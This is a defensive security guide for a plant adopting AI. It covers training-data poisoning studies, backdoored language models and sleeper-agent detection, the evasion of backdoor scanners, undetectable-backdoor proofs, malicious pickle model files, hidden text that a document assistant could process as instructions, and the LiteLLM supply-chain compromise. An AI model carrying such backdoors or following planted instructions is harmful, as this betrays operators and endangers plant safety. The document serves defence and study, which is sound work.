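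In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether an outsider could get poisoned text into training data through public comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9 percent of inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those then passed the filters that developers use. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13 percent of all pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is laborious but possible with automated posting. The effect of the poisoning also faded with later training, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40 percent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent.

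Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, obtained a more worrying result with agents. When 0.1 percent of the original training text was poisoned, the backdoor survived later clean training, was stronger in larger models, and did not show up in tests of ordinary ability. However, with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had been enough to produce gibberish, the agent misbehaved on only 1.4 percent of prompts that contained the trigger, even with 32 tries at each.

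In another fine-tuning experiment, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

The figure of 250 is therefore not a general threshold, because the number depends on the behaviour the attacker wants and on the training that follows. But an operator can no longer assume that a huge dataset makes a small amount of poisoned data harmless.

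### Experiments with industrial sensors

The pump monitor learns from measurements rather than web text, so the closest experiment is one that used data from a water treatment test plant. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 types of detector to recognise normal operation and report departures from it. They then added readings recorded during attacks to the training data, as if they were normal. These equalled between 1 and 10 percent of the original data.

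With 1 percent bad examples in the training data, the F1 scores of four of the five best detectors fell from between 0.85 and 0.88 to between 0.31 and 0.44. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Four other detectors lost at most 0.07 under any condition, although they started lower, between 0.73 and 0.81. Three of the four detectors with the large drops compare a new reading with the most similar readings in the training data, so a few bad examples can make an attack look normal. The stable detectors rely more on broad patterns in the data, which 1 percent of the examples influences less.

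The experiment used a single dataset, and the added readings probably came from many of the same attacks that the researchers later used for testing. It is therefore most informative about attackers who want the detector to overlook an event they have already chosen, which is a realistic aim for sabotage.

The plant's own simple model, which would run beside the vendor's monitor, also learns from readings that staff believe are healthy. Before choosing a type of detector, the plant's engineer could repeat the experiment on a small scale by adding known faulty readings to a copy of the training data and measuring how far each candidate's score drops. A detector that scores slightly lower on clean data may be the better choice if its score drops less.

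An attacker may not need access to the data files to corrupt training data. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers directed sound at the vibration sensors on factory machinery while a detector was being trained. The detector afterwards classified abnormal vibration as normal. The files would match what the sensors recorded, so only a separate measurement of the machine could reveal the problem.

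### How many records a reviewer has to read

Reading a random sample is an obvious way to look for bad records. If a dataset of one million records contains 250 bad ones, the chance that a sample of *n* records includes at least one is about:

1 − (1 − 0.00025)^*n*

A sample of 1,000 records gives only a 22 percent chance. A 95 percent chance requires about 12,000 records, which would take 100 hours to read at 30 seconds each.

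This assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad record on sight. If the reviewer recognises only some of them, the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one is roughly 3 ÷ (share of bad records × chance of recognising one). The table applies this formula to three cases. The last assumes that the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest of the models with 250 poisoned documents in their training data were split into documents of 1,000 tokens each.

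| Dataset | Reviewer recognises every bad record | Reviewer recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data with 1% bad readings | 300 | 1,500 |
| 250 bad records in one million | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| 250 bad documents in 260 million | 3 million | 16 million |

Recognising bad records is often the harder problem. A vibration reading with a false label is an ordinary number, and nothing in the record shows that the label is false. A reviewer who cannot recognise a bad record will miss it even after reading the whole dataset. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that many automated defences also remain largely ineffective when poisoned records look statistically normal.

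Finding one bad record also leaves the other 249 in place. Its main value is as a warning that the source needs investigation.

Small datasets, such as the vendor's 600 fault records from other plants, can be checked completely. If comparing one record with the original work order takes half an hour, the whole set takes 300 hours, and the vendor could divide this work among the plants that supplied the records. A sample of 60 would have only a 47 percent chance of including at least one of six altered records. The full check seems worth the time because these 600 records largely determine which faults the monitor can recognise.

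### Defences and what they miss

Choosing known sources comes first because it is cheap and removes much of the exposure to anonymous tampering. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) recommends that organisations know their data suppliers and confirm that those suppliers protect their data. It also notes that access controls and encryption do not adequately deal with poisoned training data. They can stop an outsider from changing a file, but they also protect any false record already in it. Even a reputable source can have a dishonest employee or an undetected intruder.

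The operator can quarantine incoming data on an isolated computer and scan it before copying it to internal systems. Scanning catches malicious code, damaged files and impossible values, such as a negative vibration level. It doesn't catch a plausible reading with the wrong label.

Hashes and digital signatures reveal changes made after the source published the data, such as tampering during download. But if someone changed the failure records before the vendor computed the hash, the hash the plant computes will still match the vendor's. NCSC-NZ and its partners also warn that a hash confirms only that a file matches what its source released.

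A lineage record lists where each part of a dataset came from and who changed it, when and why. An operator can then see, for example, that a contractor relabelled 40 bearing faults in one afternoon, and ask for the reason. The record cannot show that the first entry was true, and someone who can edit both the data and the record can hide a change. NCSC-NZ and its partners describe the more robust lineage methods as still under development, so an operator should not expect a complete history from every supplier.

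Filtering software looks for records that differ from the rest. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested a filter on recordings of spoken commands. In most cases it removed over 98 percent of the poisoned recordings, and it never removed more than 8 percent of the good ones. However, a few dozen remaining poisoned recordings were enough to make the attack succeed much more often. On a million records with 250 poisoned ones, a filter that performed this well would leave about 5 poisoned records and might discard up to 80,000 good ones. For a pump monitor, the discarded records could include examples of the rare faults it most needs to learn, because these also look unusual.

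Some filters compare new data with a small set that people have verified. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests in which five such methods failed when less than 1 percent of the verified set was poisoned. The plant should therefore protect its reference data more strictly than its other data. Filters can also fail even when the defender knows what to look for. The hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted survived 11 defences, including an AI reviewer that had a full description of the attack. Audits of the finished models sometimes revealed a problem, but they worked less well on models with backdoors.

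The last defence is to train several models on different parts of the data and compare them. A model that learned from poisoned records may disagree with the others. NCSC-NZ and its partners include this method in their guidance, although they consider it too costly for some low-risk uses. The method is not reliable against a careful attacker. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences against poisoned training data for malware detectors, including one that divided the data among five models, and found that none consistently removed the effect of the poisoning.

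How the developer divides the data probably matters a great deal. If 250 bad records are scattered at random among five parts, each part receives about 50, and all five models may learn the same error. The pump monitor's vendor could instead divide the data by origin, with ten of the 50 plants in each part. Tampering at one plant would then affect only one model, and a disagreement between the models would show which group of plants to investigate. Each model would learn from only about 120 faults, so the vendor would use these models for checking and train the final model on all the data. Comparing the models would not reveal an error that the vendor's own software introduced into all the records.

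### The pump monitor's sensor history

The operator has the most control over its own data, but years of sensor readings can contain errors even without an attack. Calibration is a common source. Suppose a transmitter reads 10 percent too low until a technician corrects it. A pump vibrating at a constant 3.0 millimetres per second is recorded at 2.7 before the correction and 3.0 after it. A model trained on the old readings may report wear in a healthy pump because the readings rose by 11 percent. If a transmitter instead starts to read too low, real wear can look like normal operation.

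The plant can keep the original readings and apply corrections to a copy. Each correction should refer to a calibration record with the date, the instrument and the readings before and after. The plant should then investigate any step change in the data that has no matching record, because the cause could be a forgotten work order or tampering.

Mislabelled faults may do more damage. A repair record usually shows when technicians replaced a bearing, not when it began to fail. If the developer labels everything before the repair as healthy, the model learns to treat early wear as normal. At one reading a minute, a pump that runs on a damaged bearing for 30 days produces 43,200 mislabelled readings, or 0.7 percent of a year's data from the plant's 12 pumps. That is not far below the 1 percent of attack readings that ruined several detectors in the water treatment experiment. The effect could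 be weaker here, because early wear may differ less from normal operation than those attacks did. Still, a maintenance engineer should decide for each repair how many weeks of earlier readings to leave out of the healthy set.

An attacker could produce the same error on purpose. In *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, a paper on networked sensors and AI in the nuclear industry, El-Khatib and Madani (2026) warn that manipulated maintenance data could teach a model to treat early signs of a fault as harmless. They add that this poisoning has a lasting effect, unlike a single false reading. Their scenarios are hypothetical but match what the water treatment experiment measured.

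The readings and repair records need protection for as long as anyone may train on them. Few people need write access to old readings, and the vendor does not need it. The archive software can compute a hash of each day's readings when the day ends and send it to a separate system that the archive's administrators cannot edit. Before each training run, staff recompute the hashes and investigate any that differ from the stored ones. This reveals later changes to the archive, but not false values sent by a transmitter. To detect those, the plant can compare the archive with the technician's handheld measurements from the same days.

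Errors can also enter when the data is exported. Ozbek and colleagues mention that misaligned time windows and careless file merging can mix abnormal readings in with normal ones. If the repair database uses local time and the sensor archive uses universal time, for example, every label may be off by an hour or more. The plant can check the export against a few known events, such as a planned pump stop, before sending it to the vendor.

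### The documents behind the document assistant

The document assistant needs protection against false documents as well as leaks. It should index only files from the plant's official document system, with their revision numbers, and drop old revisions when new ones take effect. Otherwise, anyone who can save a file in a shared folder could influence its answers. Such a file might contain a wrong torque value, or hidden text that the language model processes as an instruction.

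Confidentiality is harder to restore after a failure because, as CISA and its partners warn, engineering data keeps its value to attackers for a long time. Unlike a stolen password, which its owner can change, a stolen drawing stays accurate until the plant rebuilds what it shows. Pipes, cable routes and control logic may remain in place for decades, and a nuclear plant cannot easily redesign a cooling system after someone copies the plans. An attacker can learn from the drawings which valve matters, which sensors monitor it and which signals would have to look normal during sabotage.

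Collecting the documents in one searchable system adds to the risk, because an intruder could ask the assistant which pumps share a power supply instead of having to find and understand hundreds of separate files. The assistant should therefore check each user's access rights before it searches, so that it retrieves only documents the user could open directly.

This protection works only while the drawings remain in the index. If the vendor fine-tunes the language model on them, the original access rights do not cover the traces left in the weights. NCSC-NZ and its partners describe three ways to get information out of a trained model. In model inversion, an attacker uses the model's answers to infer general features of its training data. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the data, and training data extraction recovers actual content. El-Khatib and Madani expect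 that such attacks on nuclear systems could reveal a reactor's load pattern or the condition of its equipment.

The plant should keep sensitive drawings out of training altogether, because it is hard to predict how much an attacker could extract from a particular assistant. The assistant can look up documents when it needs them instead of being trained on them. If a vendor needs examples for training, the plant can remove names, locations and equipment numbers, or write artificial examples with the same structure. An attacker could still extract these examples, but they would do less harm.

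The pump monitor's vendor has to train on real vibration readings, but the plant can limit what the weights reveal by sending only the measurements the model needs. The plant can also forbid the vendor from using the adapted weights for other customers.

Logs of staff questions also need protection. A technician who asks how to isolate a leaking valve reveals the leak to anyone who can read the log. The log may also contain passages from the drawings that the assistant used in its answer. The plant can keep these logs on its own server, delete them after a fixed period and remove document text from error reports before sending them to the vendor.

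## Checking models and software before they enter the facility

A model trained on sound data can still arrive with something added. Someone may have replaced its file on the download site, hidden a program in it, or tampered with a library it needs. The plant can reduce these risks by sending every model, library and update through the same intake procedure before anyone installs it:

| Step | What staff do | What it can catch | What it misses |
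|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch | Download one exact version from a source chosen in advance | Look-alike names, unannounced changes of version | Tampering at the source |
| 2. Verify | Check the signature and the hash of every file | Changes made after the publisher signed | A dishonest publisher, a stolen signing key |
| 3. Scan | Search the files for malicious code without loading them | Known kinds of attack | New attacks, unfamiliar formats, backdoors in weights |
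| 4. Convert | Rewrite the model in a format that cannot run code | Code inside the model file | Code in the accompanying software, backdoors in weights |
| 5. Test | Run everything on an isolated machine | Unexpected connections, crashes, wrong outputs | Behaviour that waits for a trigger |
| 6. Store | Copy the approved files to an internal store that supplies all installations | Unapproved versions | Whatever the earlier steps missed |

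### Fetching one exact version

On many download sites, the publisher, or an intruder using the publisher's account, can later attach the same version number to different files. Staff should therefore record the hash of the version they want and reject any files that don't match it.

Staff also need to know whose account they are downloading from, since anyone can upload a copy of a popular model under a similar name. If the document assistant's vendor bundles an open-weight model, staff can download the same version from the model's developer and compare the hashes. The hashes may differ for an innocent reason, such as the vendor compressing or fine-tuning the model, but the vendor should be able to explain the difference.

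The plant can also hold each new release for two weeks before starting intake, since other users may discover in that time that it is malicious. An urgent security fix can justify a shorter wait.

### How model signing works

A hash published next to a file gives little protection, because an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the hash as well. A digital signature ties the hash to somebody's key. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, maintains a signing format for AI models, which works as follows:

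1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file in the package, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model.
2. It writes all the hashes into one list.
3. The publisher signs the whole list with a private key.
4. The software puts the list, the signature and the information needed to check them into a small separate file, an arrangement that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes layer by layer. The model files themselves stay unchanged.
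5. The buyer's software checks the signature on the list. It then recomputes the hash of every file and compares the results with the list, as the description of the tool *model-signing 1.1.1* explains.

Because one signature covers the whole list, an attacker cannot keep the genuine weights and swap only the settings.

The buyer still has to know whose key it is. According to OpenSSF, the format works with ordinary public and private key pairs, certificates, and Sigstore, a free signing service. With an ordinary key pair, the vendor could hand over its public key when both sides sign the contract. With Sigstore, an identity provider (a login service) confirms that the signer controls an account, and the buyer has to state which account and provider it expects. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to check for a specific IBM email address. A buyer who accepted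 any valid signature would accept a tampered model that an attacker had signed from their own account.

IBM's example command also skips a few housekeeping files, so the signature does not cover them. Staff can exclude them by copying only the files on the signed list.

Nvidia signs each version of the models it publishes in this format, so a plant can require signatures from its vendors without asking for anything unusual. But a valid signature shows only that the holder of the key approved these files. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that signing model files does not cover where the training data came from or what the running model outputs.

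### Build provenance

Build provenance is a signed statement from the system that built a software package. It lists the source code version, the build instructions and the hash of the finished package. A reviewer who reads the public source code can then tell whether the package came from that code or someone inserted something in between.

Provenance does not show that the source code is harmless, and an intruder who controls the build system can obtain a genuine provenance statement for a malicious package. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend reproducible builds, in which the publisher releases the components and instructions so that users can build the product themselves and compare checksums.

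This is hard for model weights. Repeating the training of a language model would cost far too much, and the same data and code can give slightly different numbers on different processors. The pump monitor's model is small enough that the vendor could try repeating the training in front of plant staff, on the same hardware and software, using random starting numbers that the plant supplies. If the hashes match, the plant knows that this data and code produced these weights, but it still has to judge the data and code themselves.

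### Why opening a model file can run a program

Some model files contain only numbers and descriptions. Others contain instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, which the computer carries out as it opens the file. The best-known format of this kind is pickle, from the programming language Python. A pickle file can make the computer fetch a function by name and call it. Developers use this to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can choose a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the model loads, before anyone uses it, and the model may work normally afterwards.

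The table draws on two comparisons of formats, by Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, and by Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*:

| Format | What the file holds | Can loading it run the sender's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding the model | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | The model's calculations and weights | Yes, by design |
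| Keras and Skops files | A text description of the model's structure, and its weights | The "safe" modes should prevent it, but have failed |
| ONNX | Weights and a structure made from a limited set of operations | Unlikely |
| Safetensors | Weights and short descriptions | No, since the format has no instructions |

Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3 percent) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The publishers of these models included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, so a plant cannot treat the format itself as a sign of attack.

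A model file can be unsafe even if it looks like plain text. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools that advertised secure loading. Each flaw let a model file run an attacker's code. Several arose because the text could name functions, which the tool then looked up and ran. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code." The developers have fixed all six flaws, but many users still download old versions of Keras.

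The researchers also asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would feel running certain commands. The average rating for one Keras command rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when its "safe mode" was on. An intake procedure should therefore name the permitted formats and software versions, so that staff do not have to rely on labels such as "safe mode".

Weight-only formats leave out the code that uses the weights, so it has to come from somewhere else. Digregorio and colleagues warn that this only moves the risk to that code. A repository may offer harmless weights alongside a malicious script that builds the model. The plant can avoid such scripts if a library it has already approved supports the same type of model.

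### What scanners have missed

A scanner examines a file without loading it. Of the five large model-sharing sites that Digregorio and colleagues reviewed, only Hugging Face documented such scanning. By April 2025, one of its scanning partners had examined 4.47 million model versions and flagged unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models.

Most of these flags probably do not indicate attacks. Digregorio and colleagues cite research that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their collection that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them all harmless. Hugging Face had returned no valid result for 685 of the pickle files.

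Missed attacks are the more serious problem. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded one file for each of the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled three files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and left one in a queue without a final label. No scanner on the site supported the format of the two "Safe" files, so the label meant only that none had found anything. One scanner also used the file's extension to decide whether to look inside. The site labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a feature that attackers can misuse.

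Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner managed to read. All three older scanners failed to read seven malicious files with unusual packaging, so PickleScan's zero makes it look better than it is. Staff should treat "could not scan" as a failed check.

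False alarms can also lead engineers to ignore real ones. An engineer who has dismissed 200 false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, PickleScan's rate would produce about 287 false alarms for each real one, and DITTO's would produce about 7.

DITTO does better because it steps through the file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, then has a language model assess whether the instructions fit normal loading. Its accuracy depends on the language model. With one alternative, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and with another it made no errors. An attacker might hide text in the file to mislead the language model, although this did not work in a preliminary test. Since DITTO's developers also assembled the benchmark, a plant should test DITTO on its own files before relying on it.

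Scanners that use lists of forbidden functions have a more basic weakness, because an attacker can look for a function that is not on the list. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates this with harmless test files that existing scanners passed. It proposes instead a restricted loader that permits only the functions a model needs. This protection is stronger, but Qin and colleagues report that the loader refused 51 of 252 harmless models.

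### Converting the model

The best solution is for the vendor to sign and deliver a file that cannot run code. NCSC-NZ and its partners write that secure formats and loading methods rarely have significant downsides, so a vendor that refuses to provide such a file should have a specific reason.

If the vendor offers only a pickle file, plant staff can convert it themselves. They load the file on a disposable machine with no network connection and no real passwords, write the weights to a new file, and copy only that file to a second machine. They then erase the first machine. The vendor's hash does not match the new file, so the plant computes its own hash and signs the file with its own key.

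Malicious code that ran during loading could have altered the weights before staff saved them. To check for this, staff run test inputs through the converted model and compare its outputs with those the vendor supplied separately. Small rounding differences are normal. A careful attacker could still alter the weights without changing these outputs, which is another reason to prefer a file from the vendor.

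ONNX would suit the pump monitor if the conversion tool supports the monitor's type of model. The format includes the model's structure, so the plant needs no separate script from the vendor. ONNX limits further training, but this does not matter for a finished model. The document assistant's language model could arrive in Safetensors format, and a library the plant has already approved could supply the structure.

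Conversion copies the weights unchanged, so any backdoor survives, as would any malware fragments hidden among the weights. NCSC-NZ and its partners note that compressing or fine-tuning a model can disrupt such fragments, though the model often performs somewhat worse afterward. But the fragments do nothing until a program extracts and runs them, so carefully checking the accompanying software seems more useful than changing a model that already works.

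### Running the system in isolation

Next, staff install the complete system on an isolated test machine. They give it imitation plant data and fake passwords, then record every program it starts, every file it changes and every connection it attempts. The pump monitor needs to read from the database and send alerts to a screen. If it also tries to contact an internet address, the vendor has to explain why.

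Staff should run the system for several days, with the clock set forward for part of that time. This takes little effort and catches some programs that are set to activate on a particular date. It would miss a program that detects the test machine or waits for a signal that isn't sent during the test.

The test also includes ordinary questions and readings with known answers. These confirm that the model works but are a poor way to find a backdoor. Suppose a language model recognises 49,152 tokens and its backdoor responds to one particular sequence of four. There are about 5.8 × 10^18 such sequences, so testing them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years.

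A backdoor can leave a model's ordinary answers unchanged. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the prompt contained a hidden phrase. The working backdoors responded to nearly every prompt that contained the phrase, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 88 percent.

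### Searching for backdoors

Researchers look for traces that training left in the model rather than guessing triggers at random. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, describes two main approaches, statistically analysing the weights and reconstructing the trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), describes a scanner that reconstructs backdoor triggers. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write freely under 510 different settings. It then collects strings that recur in the output and places each in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and changes which parts of the input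 the model attends to. Finally, the scanner tests whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour. It does not have to find the exact phrase, since part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

Khilar's method looks for a trigger in a suspect fine-tuned model without running it. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, then measures how strongly the changes act on each token. It compares the result with the same measurement for several clean models fine-tuned from the same original. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

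A third method, from *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), monitors a model's answers during use for changes in meaning compared with normal answers.

| Method | Result on models with backdoors | False alarms | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Found 36 of 41 with a fixed harmful output, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | None on 13 clean models | Mainly fixed trigger phrases; models of up to 14 billion weights |
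| Khilar | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | None on 6 clean models | Small models; needs the original model and clean comparison models |
| *Semantic Drift Analysis* | 92.5% accuracy overall | None | Tested on one model with a backdoor |

These are good results, but the samples are small. With no false alarms on 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With none on 6 clean models, it could be as high as 39 percent.

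The results also depend on the kind of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was a topic, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output related to the backdoor, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would have had little to analyze. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* shows that a detector's success on standard tests depends heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

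Khilar also designed attacks against the paper's own method. An attacker who trained the model to keep the measured trace small escaped detection every time, without reducing the model's accuracy or losing control over the backdoor. Methods that read weights also have trouble with larger models. Khilar cites a detector that separated clean from poisoned fine-tunes perfectly in models with 1.5 billion weights but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

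A clean scan is still useful evidence against fixed-phrase backdoors. Suppose the plant's staff think there is a 1 percent chance that the document assistant's model contains one. If the scanner finds 88 percent of such backdoors, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.12 percent. It hardly changes the chance of a backdoor that responds to a topic.

If the vendor has fine-tuned an open-weight model, the plant can also apply Khilar's method, using the developer's original as the trusted model. This could show what the vendor's training added, but it would not reveal a backdoor already in the original.

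### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can find. The paper gives two kinds of construction, which rest on different assumptions.

The first backdoor works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The developer adds a component that reads part of each input as a message with a digital signature and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. The developer holds the signing key and can give any input a valid signature with a tiny change. Without the key, finding even one input that sets off the backdoor would require forging a signature, which the proof assumes to be infeasible. However, the proof covers only testers who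 submit inputs and read outputs. A tester with access to the weights could find the added component fairly easily, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026).

In the second construction, even a tester who has all the weights and training data cannot find the backdoor. The developer follows the agreed training procedure but chooses its random starting numbers from a slightly altered distribution. To detect the alteration, a tester would have to solve mathematical problems that are believed, but not proved, to be too hard. Goldwasser and colleagues showed this only for two simple types of network, in which part of the network stays random and is never trained. Eggen and colleagues built similar backdoors in modern image classifiers, and these resisted all five defences they tried, but it is only a conjecture that no efficient test could find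 them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) replies to this line of work, but only for attackers who control nothing except the labels on poisoned training examples. It argues that if training can teach the trigger rule to the model, a defender can learn the rule in the same way. But the defender needs as many labelled examples of the trigger condition as the attacker used, and a plant has none at intake. The result could help after an incident, once investigators have collected some triggers.

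A scan can provide evidence of a backdoor but can never rule one out. The proofs also suggest that a vendor who controls the whole training process can hide more than someone who has only added bad labels to the training data. So if the pump monitor's vendor repeats its training, the plant should supply the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues propose this as one way to block their second construction, but it works only if the rest of the training procedure is fixed and can be checked.

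They also analyse a way to weaken a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input. The pump monitor could assess several noisy copies of each reading and combine the results. This helps if the trigger changes the reading less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows about the noise can use a larger trigger. The fixed-limit alarm and the technician's handheld meter are therefore still needed.

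### How attackers reached LiteLLM

Ordinary software can be an easier target than a model. LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to language models, could well be part of a document assistant. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the library.

The attackers started with another project, the security scanner Trivy. According to *Anatomy of a supply chain attack*, on 1 March they submitted a malicious change to Trivy's code, and the project's automated build system leaked an access token. Trivy's maintainer, Aqua, replaced its credentials, but not completely. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that on 19 March the attackers used an Aqua service account to publish a poisoned release of Trivy. They also changed 75 of the 76 version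 labels on a component that runs Trivy in other projects' build systems, so that the labels led to malicious code.

LiteLLM's build system fetched that component by label and ran it. The component leaked the token that LiteLLM's developers used to publish on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. On 24 March the attackers used the token to release LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which both stole passwords, access keys and cloud credentials. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, notes that 1.82.7 stole them only when a program loaded the affected part of the library, whereas installing 1.82.8 was enough to expose them.

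Accounts differ on how long the packages were available before PyPI blocked the library. SuperAlign gives 46 minutes and nearly 47,000 downloads, while Kuboid Secure Layer, in *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Explained*, gives about two and a half hours. The attack was discovered partly by luck, because a bug in the malicious code crashed users' computers. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* suggests that better-written code might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

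Several intake steps would have protected a plant. The malicious versions would have been gone before a two-week wait ended, and a plant that installed only a previously approved version would never have downloaded them. On an isolated machine with fake passwords, there would have been nothing worth stealing and no way for the code to send data out, and staff would probably have noticed the crash. A hash check on the new version would not have helped, because the attackers had published the package and its hash together. Build provenance might have helped, since the packages did not match LiteLLM's public source code.

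A version label is not enough, as the Trivy stage shows. A project that had pinned the component by version label would have received malicious code in 75 cases out of 76, while one that had pinned it by hash would have kept the original. Scanners also need to read many files and often run beside valuable credentials, so the plant should put its own scanners through intake and run them on a machine that has no signing keys.

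None of this would protect the plant if the attackers had used the malicious library to steal a signing key from one of the plant's vendors. When such an incident becomes public, the plant has to search its bills of materials and also ask vendors whether they used the library on their own development computers.

Attackers sometimes want computing power rather than credentials. NCSC-NZ and its partners mention a compromised AI library from 2024 that installed software for mining cryptocurrency. Mining uses a lot of computing power, so running the library for a few days on an isolated machine and recording processor use would have had a good chance of revealing it.

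### The internal store

Once a package passes, staff copy it to an internal store, and the plant's computers install software only from there. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. The plant can add libraries to the same registry and record each item's source, hash, scanner versions, test results and approver.

An intruder who can change the store can reach every system that draws from it. The plant can limit this risk by giving most computers read-only access to the store and requiring two people to approve each addition. It can also sign approved packages with a key kept on a separate device, and set the pump monitor's server to reject anything without that signature. The server then needs no connection to PyPI, Hugging Face or the vendor's download site.

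The store works only if staff have no easier route. If intake takes three months, an engineer whose document assistant is broken may install a missing library from a laptop. A plant could set a target of a few working days for small libraries from known sources and keep the longest tests for new models and anything that will run at level 3 or above.

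## Securing computing and storage hardware on site

After a model passes intake, malicious firmware in the server that runs it can still change the approved files. Antivirus programs are unlikely to detect this, because they run inside the operating system and the firmware runs beneath it.

### What is inside an AI server

| Part | What it does | Well-known suppliers | What an attacker who controls it could do |
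|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor and startup firmware | Starts the server and runs the operating system | Intel, AMD; AMI for firmware | Switch off later security checks |
| Graphics processors | Do most of a large model's arithmetic | Nvidia, AMD | Falsify results, copy weights |
| Memory | Holds weights and data during use | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Change weights while the model runs |
| Management controller | Lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off | Aspeed for the chip, AMI for firmware | Replace software, disable the server |
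| Network cards | Connect the server to the plant network | Nvidia, Broadcom, Intel | Copy or alter traffic |
| Drives and storage controller | Keep files when the power is off | Samsung, Seagate, Western Digital | Return altered files, keep deleted data |

The document assistant needs all of these parts. The pump monitor's model is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, so the plant can order its server without graphics processors and avoid their drivers, firmware and flaws.

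The company named on a server's case may have made none of the parts. Nvidia and AMD design their chips but leave most of the manufacturing to TSMC in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble many servers for better-known brands. A reseller may then add memory or drives, and an integrator may install the software.

What an attacker can change depends on where they have access. Altering a chip's circuits requires access to the design files or the chip factory. Adding a component to a circuit board requires access to the assembly line, or some time alone with the finished board. Someone in a warehouse could rewrite the firmware or replace the whole server.

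Counterfeiters usually want money, and some use simple methods. In early 2025 the German technology site Heise reported that retailers had sold used Seagate hard drives as new. Someone had reset the standard usage counters, but a second log on the drives still showed thousands of hours of operation. A plant can check both the counters and the second log on every new drive.

### Checks before the first start

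The first check is whether the seller is an authorised distributor. Authorised distributors get their stock from the maker, which can confirm the serial numbers. Buying from one makes counterfeits much less likely, but does not protect against tampering at the maker's factory.

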